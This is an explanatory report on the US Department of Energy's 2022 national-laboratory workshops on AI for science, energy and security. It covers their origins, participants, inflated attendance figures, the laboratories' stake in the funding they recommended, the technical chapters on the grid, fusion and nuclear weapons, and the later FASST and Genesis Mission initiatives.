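# The US Department of Energy's 2022 workshops on AI for science, energy and security

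## Why did the laboratories hold new workshops after the 2019 town halls?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds basic science, energy technology and the country's nuclear weapons programme, and much of that work takes place in its 17 national laboratories. In the summer of 2022, six of them (Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) held three workshops on what artificial intelligence could do for the department. Three of the six had asked their scientists much the same question at the 2019 town halls. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2023) reports the results of the 2022 workshops.

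Two parts of DOE guided the 2022 exercise. The Office of Science funds basic research and runs open scientific facilities and supercomputers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and for efforts to prevent their spread.

Some technical terms recur throughout this report. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slower physics simulation, trained on that simulation's output. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second.

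### The 2019 town halls

Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley hosted four town halls between July and October 2019, in the Chicago area, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and finally Washington. Rick Stevens of Argonne, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley chaired them. Oak Ridge advertised "broad and open discussions", whereas the 2022 workshops were by invitation.

Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science* (2020), the report on the town halls, puts attendance at more than 1,000 scientists and engineers. A DOE advisory committee later put it at over 1,300, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities. The larger number appears to count registrations. Slides from April 2020 by Stevens, Taylor and colleagues, also titled *AI for Science*, list 357 registrations for the Argonne town hall, 330 for Oak Ridge, 349 for Berkeley and 273 for Washington, a total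 of 1,309. Anyone who registered for two meetings would be counted twice, so "more than 1,000" is the safer estimate of how many people attended.

Nichols (2019), in *AI for Science Town Halls*, reminded DOE's computing advisers that the laboratories had held town halls on exascale computing in 2007. More than ten further workshops followed, then work with the advisory committee, and eventually the Exascale Computing Initiative, under which DOE developed and deployed its exascale machines. Nichols presented the AI meetings as a search for "the next big thing" to complement exascale. Since the first exascale town halls had only begun a long campaign for a large programme, a second round of AI workshops is unsurprising.

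### What the 2020 report already contained

The town hall report came out in February 2020, according to a trade-press notice, insideHPC's *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report* (2020). Sixteen expert teams each contributed a chapter on the state of the art, the grand challenges and the advances they expected over ten years. Six chapters cover the sciences: chemistry and materials, earth and environment, biology, high-energy physics, nuclear physics and fusion. Two cover manufacturing and energy infrastructure. Five cover computer science, the mathematical foundations of AI, software, data and hardware, and the last three cover imaging, AI inside instruments and sensors, and the linking of DOE's facilities.

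The town halls had already covered energy and security, although the title of the 2023 report, which names both, could suggest otherwise. The 2020 chapter on energy infrastructure uses the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US and the 2017 collapse of Puerto Rico's grid as its examples. It calls for AI that can combine data from many sources into a live picture of the grid, balance variable wind and solar supply against demand, and run digital replicas of whole cities.

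Security gets less coverage in the town hall report. Some passages discuss detecting cyber and physical attacks on infrastructure within milliseconds, and attackers who corrupt training data or feed false sensor readings to an AI system. According to Stevens and colleagues, NNSA and DOE's energy-efficiency office both took part in the town halls. But no chapter is about nuclear weapons or non-proliferation, and the two named chapter leads from outside the three host laboratories worked at Livermore and the company General Atomics.

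The 2020 report contains very little about language models. The chapter on foundations notes that researchers were "beginning" to apply language processing to the scientific literature, and that such systems could pass eighth-grade science exams. The computer science chapter is bolder, predicting that programmers will describe what they want in ordinary language or by other means, and that software will search for a program that does it. Novices would then finish tasks in a tenth of the time that experts needed with traditional tools. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could take on new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, in May 2020, three months after the report came out.

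The 2023 report claims that six major AI approaches "emerged and solidified" in the three years after the town halls. The six are surrogate models, foundation models, inverse design (starting from a wanted property and working back to a material or structure that has it), control of complex engineered systems, robotic laboratories, and AI for programming. Five of them are easy to find in the 2020 text, which discusses surrogates and "self-driving" laboratories in many chapters. The April 2020 slides also list surrogates, inverse problems and control in a chart of AI "building blocks". It is fair to say that the six approaches solidified after the town halls, but only foundation models really emerged in that period.

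### The recommendation of 2020 and the roundtables of 2022

The town hall report was, by its own description, not a detailed implementation plan. A subcommittee of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, which advises the Office of Science, drafted something closer to one in September 2020. Its report, ASCAC (2020), recommended a ten-year AI for Science initiative with four themes: applications, algorithms and foundations, software, and new hardware. The initiative would start with research and move on to development and then deployment at DOE's facilities, while research continued.

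The recommendation was that DOE fund the initiative at the same scale as the Exascale Computing Initiative and the Exascale Computing Project, the joint Office of Science and NNSA programme that built exascale software and applications. *AI for Science, Energy and Security*, a later set of slides by the workshop organisers Stevens, Carter and colleagues, mentions a seven-year, $1.8 billion computing project shared by the two offices, which matches the Exascale Computing Project. That figure is a rough guide to the recommended funding, but probably a low one, because the wider Exascale Computing Initiative also included the computers themselves.

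No AI initiative of that size had appeared by the time the workshops met. ASCAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that in July Barbara Helland, who ran the Office of Science's computing programme, presented a budget request of about $1.07 billion for the coming year. The request would continue to support AI research, but the allocations she listed included no AI initiative modelled on the exascale effort. An initiative costing $1.8 billion over seven years would need some $257 million a year, or about a quarter of the request. A coordinated national effort began only in November 2025, when the president launched the Genesis Mission by executive order.

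In the meantime DOE had widened the circle. Between December 2021 and February 2022 it ran a series of roundtables called AI@DOE, for the Office of Science, NNSA and the applied energy offices together, in collaboration with the department's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office. The aim was to identify research priorities for the next decade. The public record of the Department of Energy's *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report* (2022) lists four "mission challenges" for AI:

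- advancing scientific discovery and technological innovation
- supporting high-consequence decisions while managing risk
- making DOE more responsive to national and global issues
- helping to look after the environment and critical national infrastructure

These problems concern the whole department, whereas the chapters of the 2020 report mostly followed scientific fields. The second would be at least as relevant to a weapons laboratory or a power grid operator as to a physicist.

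Ray Grout of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Kelly Rose of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, Valerie Taylor of Argonne and Brian Van Essen of Livermore wrote the interim report. All four were also key contributors to the 2023 report, and Taylor had led Argonne's chapter teams in 2019. So the joint framing of science, energy and security was in place months before the summer workshops, and some of the same people brought it to the workshops.

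### What the organisers said had changed

The organisers gave their own answer in the slides by Stevens and colleagues, which they prepared after the workshops. Under the heading "What changed in three years?" they listed eight developments between 2019 and 2022:

- the release of language models, with ChatGPT as the example
- the take-off of artificial image generation
- AI that had "folded a billion proteins", meaning that it had predicted their three-dimensional shapes
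- hints that AI could advance mathematics
- the automation of computer programming
- an explosion of new AI hardware
- the use of AI to speed up simulations
- the arrival of the first exascale machines

The list is partly wrong as an explanation of why the workshops took place. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after all three meetings, so it cannot have prompted them, though GPT-3 could have. The hardware item was not new, since the 2020 report already mentions "an explosion of new AI hardware". That report also treats faster simulation through surrogates as an established line of work.

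The arrival of exascale computers was expected, since the April 2020 slides show the first machines arriving between 2021 and 2023. Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine, had just taken first place in the world ranking at 1.1 exaflops when ASCAC met in July 2022. Its builders expected to finish testing in September and to open it to general scientific users in January 2023. The workshop participants could plan around an exascale computer, but hardly any of them had used one.

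The remaining advances, in language and image models, protein structures, mathematics and programming, are substantial. It mattered to the organisers that the best-known ones came from companies that had devoted large amounts of computing and data to a single system.

### The case against leaving it to the grassroots

Argonne National Laboratory wrote in the 2023 report that in 2019 it had seemed that large gains would come from "grassroots adoption", with groups across the laboratories taking up AI methods wherever they found them useful. According to the report, this was still possible but would now bring only incremental advances, while other countries were investing in "transformational AI agendas". The organisers therefore concluded that the new approaches needed coordinated campaigns on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project, each with hundreds of people assembling data, training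 large models and evaluating them.

The reasoning was mainly that laboratories should share the resources needed to build large AI models. A traditional simulation code usually belongs to one research team and addresses one kind of problem, whereas a large AI model can serve many tasks. Building one also takes more resources than any single group has, so it makes sense for a whole community to do it together. The 2023 report puts the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at months of dedicated time on an exascale machine. On this view, industry would not build the models DOE needs, because companies follow their markets and hold different data.

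The argument is a good one for foundation models. A materials group with a modest grant cannot train such a model, and twenty groups that each tried would waste a lot of money.

The argument is much less convincing for the other five approaches, and the 2023 report itself contains some of the best counter-evidence. One surrogate of a fusion plasma code ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original. In cosmology, DOE scientists had used surrogates to cut the time needed to predict certain observable quantities by a factor of more than a billion. Both results predate any AI programme of the kind the organisers wanted, and neither seems incremental. However, large coordinated programmes had also produced results. The Exascale Computing Project had sped up AI projects such as ExaLearn and CANDLE, which was a collaboration with the National Cancer Institute. Nobody had compared the two ways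 of working on similar problems.

The appeal to foreign competition does not settle why the laboratories held new workshops either. In the supercomputer ranking that the 2023 report cites, Frontier reached 1,102 petaflops, while the next four machines, one of them also DOE's, totaled 1,074. The US was well ahead in computing hardware, but the ranking does not measure whether it was falling behind in scientific AI.

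In 2020, ASCAC made the related argument that scientific competition would push researchers to adopt AI quickly, but that each discipline's own culture and requirements would lead to a "patchwork" that would "almost certainly be sub-optimal". The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction, and the subcommittee had begun its inquiry by hearing from the town hall organisers.

Better evidence came from a working group of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, which had less of a stake in the answer because most of its members came from universities, companies and research institutes outside DOE. The group spent several months interviewing the department's leaders and staff at four of the 17 laboratories. Its report, SEAB (2020), describes a department with no system for sharing AI data, models or lessons learned, so that every project "has to start anew". Numerous lead researchers told the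 group that they had been forced to become AI experts to do their own science, a burden that came from leaving adoption to the grassroots.

SEAB instead proposed a permanent, well-funded body to track AI projects across the laboratories, recommend tools, run a central data repository, spread good security practice and give AI specialists a career path. DOE could do all of that without assembling hundreds of people to train large models. The case for the bigger campaigns rested on the uncertain assumption that scaling up would improve results for scientific data as it had for text and images, and in 2022 most of the evidence for this came from industry.

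## Who took part, and how did three meetings become one report?

The six laboratories ran the 2022 workshops in pairs. Each pair organised a three-day meeting at a university on two of the six AI approaches that formed the basis of the series.

| Dates in 2022 | Host | Organising laboratories | AI approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 June | Tennessee State University, Nashville | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Surrogate models; prediction and control of complex engineered systems |
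| 26–28 July | University of California, Davis | Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore | Property inference and inverse design; foundation models for scientific knowledge |
| 16–18 August | Bowie State University, Maryland | Argonne, Sandia | Robotics for autonomous discovery; programming and software engineering |

Argonne National Laboratory announced the workshops as "invite-only" and expected more than 200 researchers at each, mostly from DOE laboratories and universities, with a few from industry. People could also ask to attend. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions in AI for Science and Security* (2022), the organisers of the Davis meeting reviewed these requests before sending a registration link, and charged a fee. The announcements left "energy" out of the series title, but it had been added by August, when Oldfield (2022), in *AI for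 Security*, called the Bowie State meeting a workshop on "AI for Science, Energy, and Security".

Tennessee State and Bowie State are historically Black universities, and the organisers listed Davis as a minority-serving institution. They chose such hosts to reach under-represented groups and to let the universities' own students and staff "fully participate". But the published list of registrants has only 20 people from Bowie State, four from Davis and two from Tennessee State. At the Bowie State meeting, people from the university took notes in six of the 20 breakout sessions but chaired none. The head of its computer science department, Rosemary Shumba, did give the plenary talk, though.

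### The six AI approaches

Each approach is a method that can be used in many fields. The examples here come mainly from slides by Stevens and colleagues and from the 2023 report.

- **Surrogate models** would let climate scientists, for example, run a large set of forecasts in the time one takes now.
- **Prediction and control of complex engineered systems** means using AI to forecast how a reactor, particle accelerator or power grid will behave and to adjust its settings.
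- **Property inference and inverse design** covers both working out a material's properties from data and designing new battery materials or proteins.
- **Foundation models for scientific knowledge** would draw together what is in papers, datasets and code, and suggest hypotheses.
- **Robotics for autonomous discovery** puts AI in charge of choosing experiments, which robots carry out and whose results guide the next choice.
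- **Programming and software engineering** means using AI to write, translate and speed up scientific code, for instance when a laboratory buys a computer with a new kind of processor.

### From sixty breakouts to 19 chapters

All three meetings followed much the same timetable, which Argonne National Laboratory printed in an appendix to the 2023 report. The first morning had welcomes, talks and an overview by Rick Stevens. After lunch the participants split into ten "domain" breakouts, each applying one of the two approaches to a problem area such as climate science, manufacturing or biomedicine. They reported back the next morning, then split into ten "technology" breakouts, which covered five subjects for each approach: mathematics, software, data, hardware and workflows (the chains of steps that carry data between instruments and computers). The technology groups reported on the third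 morning, and a smaller group stayed on to write.

That makes 20 breakouts per workshop and 60 in all. The Nashville agenda appears to mislabel one technology session as "Bio and Health Science", the title of a domain session the day before. Going by the pattern, it should have been the mathematics session.

Only the Bowie State agenda lists the people who ran each session. On 16 August, Arvind Ramanathan of Argonne chaired a breakout session on robotic laboratories in biology, chemistry and materials, including how AI should choose the next experiment. Joshua Schrier of Fordham University was co-chair and Dinali Jayawardana of Bowie State was the scribe. They had an afternoon to discuss the subject and ten minutes the next morning to report back. Jayawardana then took notes in a second session, on software for autonomous discovery, which Brian Van Essen of Livermore chaired with Mike Grosskopf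 of Los Alamos. The first session's subject became chapter 5 of the report, and the second's falls within chapter 11. Ramanathan, Van Essen and Grosskopf were key contributors to the text.

The report's chapters closely match the workshop sessions in two of its four parts. Part one has six chapters, one for each AI approach. Part three has five, one for each technology subject, and these chapters draw on 30 technology breakouts.

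Part two required much more rearranging. The 30 domain breakouts dealt with subjects such as water, fusion or software for control systems, whereas the four chapters follow DOE's own organisation: the Office of Science, the energy offices, NNSA, and the Earthshots, a group of clean-energy initiatives. Sorting the discussions by the office that might fund the work was sensible for a planning document, but it made the text a less direct record of what people had said.

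Part four of the report covers workforce and ethics, scale, computing resources and data infrastructure, and it has the least basis in the workshops. Some of the 60 breakouts were about data, but none were about workforce, ethics or scale. The closest agenda items were a talk on bias and an hour on building a diverse research community, both at Davis.

### Who wrote it, and when

Each organising laboratory had one seat on the programme committee:

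- Jonathan Carter, Lawrence Berkeley
- John Feddema, Sandia
- Doug Kothe, Oak Ridge
- Rob Neely, Lawrence Livermore
- Jason Pruet, Los Alamos
- Rick Stevens, Argonne

Ceren Susut-Bennett was the DOE contact. Charlie Catlett and Emily Dietrich, both of Argonne, edited the report. It also credits 39 key contributors, grouped by institution rather than by chapter.

The three workshop timetables set aside only about six hours in total for writing, so most of the drafting must have happened after the last workshop ended in August 2022. The authors were still consulting web pages on 12 May 2023. Their executive summary cites an April 2023 open letter from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and they note in a footnote that ChatGPT grew to 100 million users while they were compiling the report.

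It is harder to tell when the undated material was written, because Argonne printed the agendas and the lists of registrants but not the scribes' notes or the breakout reports. An outside reader can tell that a subject was on the agenda, but not what a group concluded about it, whether anyone disagreed, or what the writers added afterwards.

The report's cover is dated May 2023 by Argonne National Laboratory, but the laboratories released it on 12 June, when Thomas (2023) announced it for Livermore in *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*. The only change listed in the corrected version of 9 May 2024 is a missing citation restored to a passage on particle accelerators.

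### How many people attended?

Published attendance figures differ. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility said in a press release that more than 1,000 scientists, engineers and staff took part in the 2022 sessions. The report itself gives "well over a thousand" researchers for seven workshops, which combines the four town halls of 2019 with the three meetings of 2022. Stevens and colleagues later put ">1300 researchers" above a timeline from 2019 to 2022, and Stevens (2024) repeated the number in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*.

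The combined list of registrants for 2022 has 410 entries. Three people seem to appear twice under different forms of their names, so about 407 people registered.

| Affiliation | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The six organising laboratories | 239 | 58% |
| Other DOE laboratories | 70 | 17% |
| Universities | 52 | 13% |
| Companies | 27 | 7% |
| Government | 18 | 4% |
| Civil society | 2 | under 1% |
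| Other (the Y-12 weapons plant and Japan's RIKEN institute) | 2 | under 1% |

The list of participants is probably incomplete. Quincy Quick of Tennessee State and Cristina Davis of UC Davis were on the programme to welcome participants to their campuses, but neither is listed. Seven of the key contributors are also missing, though they could have written without attending. The list may also include people who registered but did not attend.

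Even so, the press release would be right only if the list omitted nearly 600 people. A total of about 400 also fits three meetings of roughly 200 people each, if many people went to more than one. The most likely explanation is that the press office reported the total for both years as the 2022 figure. The figure of 1,300 looks like a similar mistake, because the 2019 town halls alone had 1,309 registrations. The figure to cite for the 2022 workshops is roughly 400 registrants.

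### Laboratories recommending investment in laboratories

An obvious objection to the report is that its authors were recommending money for their own employers. Three-quarters of the registrants worked at DOE laboratories, and another 17 people worked for DOE itself, including NNSA. The laboratories' share was even larger among those more closely involved in writing the report. At Bowie State, people from the six organising laboratories held 34 of the 40 chair and co-chair positions, and only two of the positions went to anyone outside the DOE laboratories. Of the 39 key contributors, 38 were laboratory staff. The other was Mary Ann Leung of the Sustainable Horizons Institute, which already worked with the laboratories on widening their workforce.

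The organisers also assumed part of the answer when they asked participants to identify the "high-level investments needed for DOE to lead the world" in AI for science and security. Every chapter on DOE's offices has a section headed "Investment Needed for Achievement". Groups could argue about what to buy, but they had no obvious place to argue that DOE should spend the money elsewhere, or that a university or company should do the work.

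The approaching end of the Exascale Computing Project gave the laboratories another reason to want a new programme. Kothe, one of the six committee members, directed the project, which was due to end in December 2023. Lori Diachin, who spoke for the project at a June 2023 meeting of the advisory committee ASCAC, said that it involved just over 800 people at the laboratories, the equivalent of 400 full-time jobs. Stevens told the same meeting that an AI initiative would be an opportunity to reassign some of them.

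The laboratory staff who took part knew the subject. They run DOE's supercomputers and large instruments, and hardly anyone else could judge what AI might do for classified weapons work. Outsiders also contributed. About a fifth of the registrants came from outside DOE and its sites, academics gave four of the five plenary talks, and Tina Park of the non-profit Partnership on AI gave the talk on bias.

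But some of the outsiders had an interest in the outcome. Of the 27 company registrants, 20 worked for firms that make chips or computers, which DOE would need to buy in large quantities for the programme under discussion. Two came from Google and none from OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, although the case for large models relied heavily on what such companies had done.

The reply works well for the technical chapters but badly for the claims about how large a programme should be and who should run it. If a plasma physicist at a laboratory reports that a surrogate is fast and accurate, others can check the result, so the physicist's employer hardly matters. But Stevens was an associate director of a DOE laboratory when he called DOE "the natural leader for developing trustworthy, responsible AI" in a press release carried by Business Wire. The Secretary of Energy's more independent working group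 had looked at similar problems in 2020 and proposed something more modest.

### What the advisory committee asked

ASCAC could have provided an outside check, but it had little to do with the workshops while they were going on. It met on 21 and 22 July 2022, days before the Davis workshop, and the minutes do not mention the series. All three workshops were over by its next meeting, on 30 September, but the minutes of that meeting contain no progress report on them.

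According to ASCAC, committee member Tony Hey sharply criticised DOE at the September meeting. He pointed to four earlier workshops (presumably the town halls) and complained that the department still had no coordinated programme in AI for science, whereas the National Science Foundation had its AI Institutes. Later in the meeting he said that DOE had two things universities lacked: data from its large facilities, and exascale computers. He added that earlier reports had made these points and that it was time to act.

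Barbara Helland of the Office of Science did not dispute this. She answered that AI had to compete with other DOE initiatives, such as the Earthshots. The exascale project had succeeded, she said, because people outside the department had taken its case to Congress, and new efforts would need similar support. Her answer helps explain why the laboratories would want a substantial public report even after Hey complained that the earlier ones had not led to a programme.

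Stevens presented the finished report to ASCAC on 13 June 2023, the day after its release. He said the report was not an implementation plan, but he described a follow-on initiative called STRIDES (Secure, Trustworthy, Reliable artificial Intelligence for Discovery, Energy, and Security). STRIDES would pay for large research centres on the workshop themes, shared AI technology, work on ethics and on aligning AI with human values, and dedicated time on DOE's computers and experimental facilities. It could be "several times the size" of the Exascale Computing Project. He had used the same slides to brief congressional staff.

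The members' questions were mostly about whether the technology would work. Roscoe Giles raised the risk that scientific foundation models would fabricate information. Stevens thought better training data and human feedback would reduce the problem, but said models were unlikely ever to be completely accurate and would need some way to detect when they had done so. Gilbert Herrera asked about reliability and uncertainty. Satoshi Matsuoka's point was probably the most awkward for the plan. He said many fields do not collect data in the quantity or form that large models need. Biologists, for instance, often repeat an experiment far too few times. Stevens agreed, and added that DOE had no coherent way of handling data across its offices.

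According to the minutes, nobody questioned the size of the initiative or whether the laboratories should lead it. Three of the committee members present, Silvia Crivelli, Valerie Taylor and Leung, were among the report's key contributors, so the committee was not entirely independent of it. Taylor asked how the computing community could help, and Stevens called on the community to unite behind the initiative as it went through the budget process. The committee voted that day to accept a separate report on international competitiveness, but the minutes record no vote on this one.

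Hey called again for faster action, saying that the need was urgent and DOE should have dealt with it earlier. He asked how the new federal budget ceiling would affect the funding. Stevens replied that it was difficult to predict how quickly Congress would act. At best, he said, money could arrive that year or the next, as a follow-on to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that supported American chip-making and research.

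## What did bringing in energy and national security change?

National security gained a much larger role than energy did in running the 2022 workshops. The Office of Science and NNSA guided the series together, and one of NNSA's three laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) helped to organise each workshop. NNSA's laboratories also had half the seats on the programme committee, whereas Office of Science laboratories had hosted all four town halls in 2019.

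No applied-energy laboratory led a workshop. The National Energy Technology Laboratory introduced the topic of energy at the Bowie State meeting, and the report had one key contributor from that laboratory and one from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Argonne National Laboratory had planned to invite specialists from DOE's energy programmes, even though the series title did not include "energy" until August.

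This imbalance matters because DOE's energy offices mostly pay for research and would rely on others to use the results, whereas NNSA's own laboratories design the weapons to which it would apply AI. Private companies and public utilities own and run most of the electricity grid, so any plan for using AI on the grid depends on them. Most of the company registrants, however, worked for chip and computer firms.

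### The grid and the Earthshots

The energy chapter covers DOE's offices for renewables and efficiency, electricity, fossil fuels and carbon management, and nuclear power. Its clearest example is the grid, where operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, even in places where they have few sensors. According to Argonne National Laboratory, operators could forecast steady demand quite accurately but were far worse at predicting how it would respond to rapid changes. More wind and solar power would make fluctuations in voltage and frequency more common.

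The proposal was to train a single model on data as varied as anonymised readings from smart equipment, public records of new infrastructure, and social media. The model would estimate what was happening in the parts of the grid that operators could not see, helping them shorten power cuts.

But power companies hold much of the data and often cannot share it for reasons of security, privacy or competition. One solution is federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes. Those changes can still leak information, so the chapter also calls for models whose training data nobody could recover.

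Serious failures are also rare, so a model may train on years of data that include no large blackout and then misclassify the early signs of one. Such a mistake could be very expensive. Estimates of the cost of the Texas power cuts of February 2021 run as high as $130 billion.

Conventional computing had already achieved much on power grid problems. ExaSGD, an exascale project of five national laboratories, worked out how to run power stations economically across hundreds of thousands of scenarios on a grid the size of the US. Its software relied on mathematical optimisation, and the team offered it as a base for others to add AI to.

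A separate chapter deals with the Energy Earthshots, six DOE initiatives that each set a cost target and a deadline for a clean technology. They cover hydrogen, long-duration storage, carbon removal, enhanced geothermal power, floating offshore wind and industrial heat.

One example is the electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Its designers start from a concept, work down to requirements for each part, and check every stage in simulation. Then they build and test the parts and assemble them into larger and larger units, often connecting real hardware to a simulation of the rest of the system. Most of the development cost comes from these hardware tests. The tests produce a lot of data, but engineers typically use it only for basic calibration of their models.

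AI would make fuller use of that data. After each test, software would compare the results with the electrolyser's digital twin, a virtual copy that engineers update to match the real device. The software would then correct the twin, rerun the design calculations and revise the requirements before the next test. Designers would need fewer tests of the whole system, which are the most expensive. The writers hoped that in 10 to 20 years, engineers would supply a concept and some objectives, and AI would work out the options for them to choose from.

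This is a sensible way to design complicated machines, but the link to the Earthshots is weak. The chapter's main example of what goes wrong without good design tools is the F-35 fighter, which ran roughly $200 billion over budget. The chapter gives no estimate of how much AI would lower the price of hydrogen. Better design could lower that price only so far, because electricity is usually the largest cost of running an electrolyser.

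The most practical request in the chapter, and probably the cheapest, is for DOE to fund public libraries of generic component models, which researchers could use without access to suppliers' trade secrets. ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, had already done this for transmission grids, which prompted a burst of new work.

### A fusion model 5,000 times faster

The most impressive energy result in the 2023 report was in fusion. It did not depend on the wider remit, since the Office of Science funds fusion research and the 2020 report already had a chapter on it. Many experimental fusion reactors use a magnetic field to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles. A code called GTC simulates how the particles and fields affect each other. It reduces the computation by averaging out each particle's fast circling around the field lines, but it still needs a lot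 of computing time.

The surrogate, SGTC, replaces that calculation with a deep-learning model that makes a prediction from a description of the plasma, without working through the physics step by step. Argonne National Laboratory says it is more than 5,000 times faster, so a simulation that took a day would take about 17 seconds.

The greater hope is to control a plasma during an experiment. Plasmas sometimes escape confinement suddenly, in what physicists call a disruption, and can damage the reactor. A fast enough model could give a warning in time to move the plasma into a safer state. The 5,000-fold figure is only relative to the original code's speed, so it doesn't establish whether SGTC is fast enough. Disruptions can develop within thousandths of a second, and a controller needs its answer sooner than that.

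Validation was also unfinished. A surrogate has to agree with its parent code on cases outside its training data, and the code has to agree with experiments. Physicists had validated GTC only against existing machines. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is meant to produce a plasma that its own fusion reactions keep hot, which earlier reactors of its type had not achieved. Surrogates are least reliable in conditions unlike those in their training data, so the report gives high priority to "intensive future validation studies".

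Surrogates also take a lot of computing to set up. Argonne estimates elsewhere in the report that making one for an exascale application takes tens to hundreds of runs of the original code. This is worthwhile only if people then use the surrogate many more times than that.

### Nuclear weapons and non-proliferation

The NNSA chapter sets out five problems. Four follow the life of a weapon: discovering materials, designing parts and systems, manufacturing and certifying them, and monitoring the weapons in the stockpile. The fifth is detecting nuclear weapons work elsewhere in the world. The main aim is speed. NNSA takes more than a decade to manufacture the first production unit of a weapon, and the hope was that AI could shorten this considerably.

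NNSA had planned much of this before the workshops. Its three laboratories began a joint machine-learning initiative in fiscal year 2019, and its simulation programme held planning meetings that gave the chapter what Argonne National Laboratory calls "a significant baseline". The five problems also match a strategy that NNSA was about to publish. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much the workshop participants added.

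In manufacturing, sensors would monitor each part during production, and a trained model would judge whether it met the requirements. A part that passed would be "born qualified" and need no lengthy inspection. NNSA also makes radiation-resistant chips, but about 100,000 times fewer than commercial factories do. Those factories improve their methods by making huge numbers of chips. AI might help NNSA find more of these improvements in the detailed records of its small batches.

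Non-proliferation analysts have more data than they can read, including satellite and seismic measurements, shipping documents, scientific papers and social media. Hardly any of it concerns a secret weapons programme. AI would pick out the combinations that deserve an analyst's attention. The chapter warns that without more investment the result will be "unmetered global nuclear proliferation". It offers no evidence for this prediction, which doesn't account for inspections, export controls and ordinary intelligence work.

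A language model adapted to weapons engineering could help NNSA staff investigate component failures. When a component fails, staff write a "significant findings report" and look for the root cause. This can take someone months, because the evidence may be anywhere in the documents on design, manufacturing, testing and qualification. The model could summarise those documents, find earlier failures with similar symptoms and suggest where to look. Office of Science laboratories could use the same technology to search the scientific literature.

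This would be a good first application, because an engineer could check each suggestion against the records. But a list of similar failures does not establish a cause. The same symptom might come from ageing, a manufacturing defect or the test equipment, which NNSA has often rebuilt or upgraded since it first accepted the part. The chapter describes finding a root cause from sparse data as the biggest challenge in monitoring the stockpile. The model could also miss the relevant record without the user noticing.

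A shortage of examples makes most of the chapter's proposals harder. NNSA has many systems only in small numbers, few of them fail, and money and hardware limit how many it can test. The US has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992. Simulated failures could fill some of the gaps, but the models of aged materials needed to produce them did not yet exist.

Weapons laboratories also have to show how far they can trust a prediction before they use it to certify anything. For simulations, the chapter proposes replacing the slowest part of a physics code with a surrogate model while software estimates the uncertainty of each answer. If the uncertainty is too high, the original code runs instead, and its result goes into the surrogate's training data. This works only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable, which the chapter lists among the advances still to come.

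Secrecy weakens the financial case for a joint programme. The organisers had justified the expense of large models by arguing that whole communities could share them, but NNSA keeps many of its tools and data on restricted or classified networks. According to the chapter, experts inside the DOE laboratories must also guide the preparation of each dataset, a job that "cannot be delegated to any other organization". NNSA and open science could share computers, software and mathematical methods, but often not data or finished models.

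### From the funding request to the Genesis Mission

Argonne National Laboratory's request for campaigns on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project could mean one programme of that size or six, one for each AI approach. One would cost about $257 million a year, and six would cost about $1.5 billion a year, or $10.8 billion over seven years. The investment sections of the energy, Earthshot and NNSA chapters give no amounts that would show which is meant. However, the report calls for hundreds of people for each campaign, and Stevens and colleagues called in their slides for "a national effort in the tradition of nuclear and high energy physics". Both suggest the larger figure.

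On 7 September 2023, the Senate energy committee held a hearing on AI and DOE's role in American competitiveness and security, with Rick Stevens among the witnesses. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. As Stevens summarised it, the order required DOE to work with partners to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. DOE also had to report on how AI could improve grid planning, and to develop tests for AI-related nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

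His slides describe the order as "consistent with" DOE's priorities in the 2023 report. The order does not cite the report, so this shows only that a workshop organiser saw a resemblance. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The workshops are connected much more directly to FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), which DOE announced in May 2024. Stevens's presentation of the case for FASST describes the workshops as part of the planning and links to their report. The plan had one branch for open science and another for national security, which shared software and exascale computers. Energy was again missing from the name, although the proposed models covered the grid, clean energy and carbon management.

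In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise up to $2.4 billion a year for FASST for five years. The bill never became law, and even if it had, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

Trump's November 2025 executive order put DOE in charge of the Genesis Mission and created an "American Science and Security Platform" to bring together computers, data, AI models and automated laboratories. The platform is close to what the 2023 report proposed, but the order does not mention the report or the workshops. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the first projects covered "energy, discovery science, and national security", the same three areas as the 2023 report.

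The Genesis Mission's projects look less like the campaigns of the 2023 report. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year, including 12 new ones in the programme's second phase. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put the second-phase awards at $159 million, or about $13 million per project. That is a large research grant, but it would not pay hundreds of people for several years.

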